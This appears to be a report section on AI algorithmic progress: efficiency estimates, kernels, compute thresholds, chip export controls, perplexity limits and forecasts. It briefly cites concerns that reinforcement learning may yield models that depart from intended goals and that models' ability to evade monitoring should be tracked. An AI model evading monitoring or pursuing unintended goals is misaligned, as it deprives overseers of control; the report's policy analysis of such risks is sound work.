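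The two measures may differ for several reasons. The price data start in April 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT's launch, so they miss any rapid early falls. The benchmark figure holds quality fixed, which Dao's figure probably doesn't, and it also counts the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Companies also seldom change the price of an existing proprietary model, so the measured fall comes largely from new models that reach an old score more cheaply. A kernel that cuts a provider's costs may therefore not change its prices until it releases its next model.

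The fall that remains after adjusting for hardware also includes gains from kernels, quantisation, better data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output), so it covers more than the word "algorithm" suggests. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that distillation is the main cause of the threefold yearly fall. A commenter objected that distillation gives a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep prices falling, because a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from this year's best model might match the score of a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from last year's best. The commenter accepted that, and agreed that much of such a gain comes from data.

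Although a given level of performance has become cheaper, people who want the best model have not paid less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Training compute from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate for training is by Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to the perplexity scores of hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

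Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind that number. They trained small models, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the recurrent design that was standard before the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

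They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In an early version of the results, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Between those two points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Later improvements to the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every size.

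Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data (the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022) | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, so that multiplied gains add up. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other untested improvements or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

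If they are right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only makes it bigger. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but compared with an ordinary Transformer they would improve only once, by a factor of two.

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Ho's method makes this error. The data after 2018 include models of many sizes and dates, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should show no progress. But the commenter conceded that date and compute rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

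The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Catching up and the role of data

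Estimates for recent years are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined benchmark score, it tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level by a given date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

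These numbers measure how fast others can catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower can distil the leader's model, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train that model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Each trend line also rests on only a handful of models, which is why one score level gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year.

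In February 2026, Ho published a new estimate in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. His best guess was now a 10-fold gain a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He found this figure hard to believe as a measure of algorithms, because it implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not very different in design. He concluded that most of the gain probably came from better data, and that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

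He took the argument from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train models on raw web text. They now spend billions of dollars on training text that is filtered, often synthetic, and aimed at the skills they want. But Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more again, including DeepSeek's latent attention and a new training method called Muon.

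In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han ran an experiment comparing model designs from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2, and open datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data accounted for most of the improvement in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. But they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

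A commenter told Byrnes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign of algorithmic gains, but Byrnes thought data could explain it just as well, since DeepMind's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books.

Data probably explains some estimates and scale others. The 2024 study measured perplexity on fixed texts. Byrnes notes that better training data improves this measure only slightly, so the Transformer's growing advantage with scale is the better explanation for that study's result. The recent estimates use benchmarks, where targeted data helps a great deal. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains cannot explain. However, the effects of data and algorithms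 are hard to separate, because algorithms produce synthetic data, and the practice problems used in reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method.

### Where kernels are counted

Most of Dao's work hardly appears in the training estimates, because those estimates count FLOP and a kernel changes how fast a chip performs them. Gundlach and colleagues cite FlashAttention as an example of progress their measure omits. Price estimates do include this kind of progress. The techniques in this report affect the two measures as follows.

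| Improvement | FLOP for the same result | Cost of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Better architecture or data | falls | falls |
| Mixture of experts | falls | falls |
| FlashAttention | rises slightly | falls |
| Quantisation | unchanged | falls |
| Speculative decoding | rises | falls |

Byrnes groups kernels, quantisation and speculative decoding as "optimizations". He thinks they can save a lot compared with a hasty first version, perhaps 20-fold, but that the savings cannot keep multiplying year after year. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

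He also warns that people easily count them twice. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips at 60% utilisation and buys 10,000 more. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilisation drops to 40% until engineers improve the software and bring it back to 60%. Useful compute has doubled, but someone who multiplies the doubling of compute by the 1.5-fold gain from better software will report a tripling. The same can happen when engineers rewrite a model to use a new chip's low-precision arithmetic, since the chip's higher peak speed already includes that gain.

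Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this mistake when he guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Amodei's description included running models more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes pointed out that this rate would compound to a 16,000-fold improvement over seven years. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei counted, since he says he has never trained a language model and Amodei can see internal results that outsiders cannot.

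Published utilisation figures support Byrnes on training. Another commenter listed 30% for a single GPU in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% for a system of 12,000 GPUs. The commenter argued from these figures that Byrnes's 20-fold figure was far too high and that 2-fold was closer. Byrnes then rewrote the passage to say that the work mostly keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger.

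For a rough idea of the proportions, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold fall might come from multiplying factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for optimisations. He did not measure these factors, and other combinations would also fit.

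Engineers also have to optimise again for every new chip, so their contribution can't be cleanly separated from the chip's. Dao and his colleagues, for example, redesigned FlashAttention for Hopper chips and again for Blackwell. In statistics that assume steady utilisation, the resulting speedup counts as hardware progress.

Inference probably leaves more room for such work than training does, because utilisation can be much lower during generation. Dao's forecast of another tenfold fall in costs is therefore easier to believe for inference than for training. Where the kernels are already good, though, most of that fall would have to come from new chips and sparser models.

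## Do efficiency gains weaken rules and forecasts based on compute?

Dao has taken little part in this debate. He came closest in 2023, when he told Latent Space that openly released models would shift the balance away from companies that sell access to closed ones, because more businesses would adapt and run their own. He does not seem to have spoken about compute rules since, so we can only infer what his work implies for them, and that depends on the kind of efficiency.

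A faster kernel shortens a training run but leaves its FLOP count almost unchanged. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, lasts 29 days at 40% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. A regulator who counts FLOP would treat the two runs alike. But the faster kernel weakens a limit on how many chips a rival country can buy, because 10,000 chips can now do the work of 15,000. Better architectures and better data reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, which weakens both kinds of rule.

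### Compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

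The European Commission can change its compute threshold without passing a new law, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not that risky. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

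Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The table shows the FLOP it would take later at two rates of progress, close to Ho's 2024 and 2026 estimates.

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

After two years at the faster rate, reaching the capability takes only 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Much of the faster rate probably comes from better data, but the developer stays under the threshold either way.

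Something like this has already happened. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. V3 at least matched GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and, by outside estimates, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, since small models keep overtaking larger, older ones. She also noted that developers can add capability after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer. She preferred thresholds that change with the field and account for other signs of risk. If Dao is right that inference efficiency now drives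 progress, her point about capability added after training has become more important, because compute spent on reasoning does not count as training FLOP.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection. Tests of the model itself should then decide what its developer has to do. Compute suits this first step because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. The filter can still be useful if it catches some harmless models, but it is much less useful if it misses dangerous ones, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them as efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train them.

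*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, examines which models a compute threshold misses. Greater efficiency lets more people reach an existing capability, but it also lets the developers with the most chips go further. New dangers should therefore usually appear first in the largest training runs, which a threshold covers. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later, and their training runs may never exceed the threshold.

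The threshold then gives regulators some time before developers can train a model with a dangerous capability without crossing it. If the capability first appears in a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the compute needed to reproduce it falls below the EU's line after about two years at the threefold rate and after one year at the tenfold rate. Regulators could lower the line to keep up, but they would then have to inspect many more models, most of them harmless.

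### DeepSeek and chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million. Technology shares fell sharply after its reasoning model R1 followed in January, and many people asked whether the controls had failed.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. They pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, which engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to do. The article said that China will have both these methods and leading chips once it can make such chips itself. It added that buyers can get restricted chips on the black market or use chips located in other countries.

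Ashley Lin and Heim disagreed in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argued that we can learn little from V3 about controls that work, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the 2022 rules, but it matched the performance of the banned H100, and the US government didn't ban it until October 2023. DeepSeek also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and its founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. Lin and Heim also pointed out that if scarcity produced the best research, startups with few chips would lead the field.

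FlashAttention partly fits both accounts. A university group with far fewer chips than a large AI company wrote it, which gives some support to Brookings. But the group published the code, so the companies with the most chips also benefited, as Pilz and his co-authors would expect. DeepSeek also published latent attention, and Dao's group built on it.

Dario Amodei defended the export controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, noting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions to train. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. On that view, efficiency gains let each chip do more, but the country with more chips still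 wins. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had an interest in the outcome. Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

A country without enough chips to train such a model might steal one. It would still need chips to run the model for many users, or to run many copies at once, but better inference kernels would let it do this with fewer chips.

Inference also makes it harder to decide which chips to restrict. RAND wanted to stop exports of the H20, although the H100 has 6.7 times its computing performance. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but it has high memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. An export control based only on FLOP/s would let through a good inference chip.

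Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that by July 2026 cheap Chinese models could increasingly compete with the most advanced products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet a later Brookings article describes Chinese laboratories, especially startups, as short of compute because of the controls and a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls therefore look more like a handicap that efficiency partly offsets than a policy that backfired. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls, and the lack of money would have held the startups back anyway.

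### Limiting capability instead of compute

A rule based on what a model can do would not need adjusting every time training became more efficient. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to go below a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

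On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

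A perplexity limit would still catch a new architecture that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, whereas a FLOP threshold would miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who thought perplexity a much better measure than compute because gains in compute efficiency seemed to be a large part of recent progress.

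In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's own figures for its models' log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The scores alone don't show whether bigger training runs or better methods caused the change. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase and was fairly small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

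Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models give the same probability to a whole text, for a total loss of 910. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the models' log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.57, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this if everyone used the same text.

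Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity trend and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Perplexity measures only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks developers could make a model's perplexity look worse with almost no effort and without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement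 learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. A perplexity limit would therefore at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies under a limit would presumably work harder on improvements it didn't cover.

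Unused progress could also build up. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that laboratories would keep finding better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using fully. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, capability could jump, and the new methods might leak to others in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would also limit algorithmic research. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because it would provide more time and could be improved later.

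Each kind of limit leaves different gains uncovered:

| Improvement | Limit on training FLOP | Limit on chips | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training kernels | holds | weakens | holds |
| Better architecture or pretraining data | weakens | weakens | holds |
| Better reinforcement learning | weakens | weakens | weakens |
| Cheaper inference | weakens | weakens | weakens |

Dao's recent work falls largely in the bottom row, because efficient generation allows extra reasoning and reinforcement learning, neither of which changes the underlying model's perplexity.

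### Forecasts

Forecasters often project effective compute by multiplying the growth of physical compute by the rate of algorithmic progress. The algorithmic rate is much less certain, and errors in it compound. The table assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year. Its algorithmic rates are the threefold and tenfold rates used above and the two ends of Ho's 2026 interval.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute after 5 years | Time to a millionfold increase | Pace left if physical compute stopped growing |
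|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33,000-fold | 6.6 years | 33% |
| 3-fold | 250,000-fold | 5.6 years | 44% |
| 10-fold | 100 million-fold | 3.7 years | 62% |
| 50-fold | 320 billion-fold | 2.6 years | 74% |

Effective compute after five years differs by a factor of about 400 between the 3-fold and 10-fold rows, but the date of a millionfold increase moves by less than two years. That shift is still a large error for anyone planning a safety programme. Counting a gain twice, which Byrnes warned against, moves the date in the same way.

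Some forecasters instead extend a past trend in capability, which cancels part of the error in their estimate of algorithmic progress. If they overestimate past progress, they also conclude that each tenfold increase in effective compute bought less capability, so their forecast date stays the same. The estimate matters again when chips and algorithms stop advancing together, for example because of export controls or an electricity shortage. The last column shows this case, assuming that capability rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute and that algorithms keep improving at the old rate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, the true figures are lower.

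Epoch AI tries to separate the two factors by combining an index of model capability with data on training compute. The index also shows how a change in methods can break a trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

METR avoids the split by measuring capability directly. It tracks the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, mostly on software tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update, gives a similar 3.5 months for recent models, compared with 7 months, or 3.3-fold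 growth a year, in METR's original estimate.

A forecaster can extend this trend without knowing how much of it came from chips, kernels, data or reinforcement learning, but the trend cannot show what would happen if one of them stopped improving. A tenfold increase in task length is also not the same as a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. METR's title points to a practical problem too, which is that testers have to keep finding longer tasks that they can still score.

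### Software progress without more chips

Efficiency gains matter most if AI systems do the research themselves. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles without new hardware. Progress then accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, because each efficiency doubling comes sooner than the last. If efficiency doubles less than once, progress slows unless chips or people are added.

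Nobody has measured this number well. In a November 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Parker Whitfill said the debate's data and assumptions were shakier than most people realise and asked for experiments. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued there that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results might slow even millions of automated researchers. Chips could also be a bottleneck, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Lin and Heim made that argument about China, and it applies equally to a laboratory of automated researchers, particularly if the most valuable ideas only work at large scale.

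*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. There is already some evidence that AI helps with the engineering. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

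Kernels are probably the easiest part of this research to automate, since an agent can test one in seconds on a single GPU, and agents have already beaten Dao's kernels. But a kernel can't run faster than full utilisation of the GPU allows, however many AI researchers work on it. A long acceleration would therefore have to come from new architectures, training methods or data, which usually take much more compute to test.
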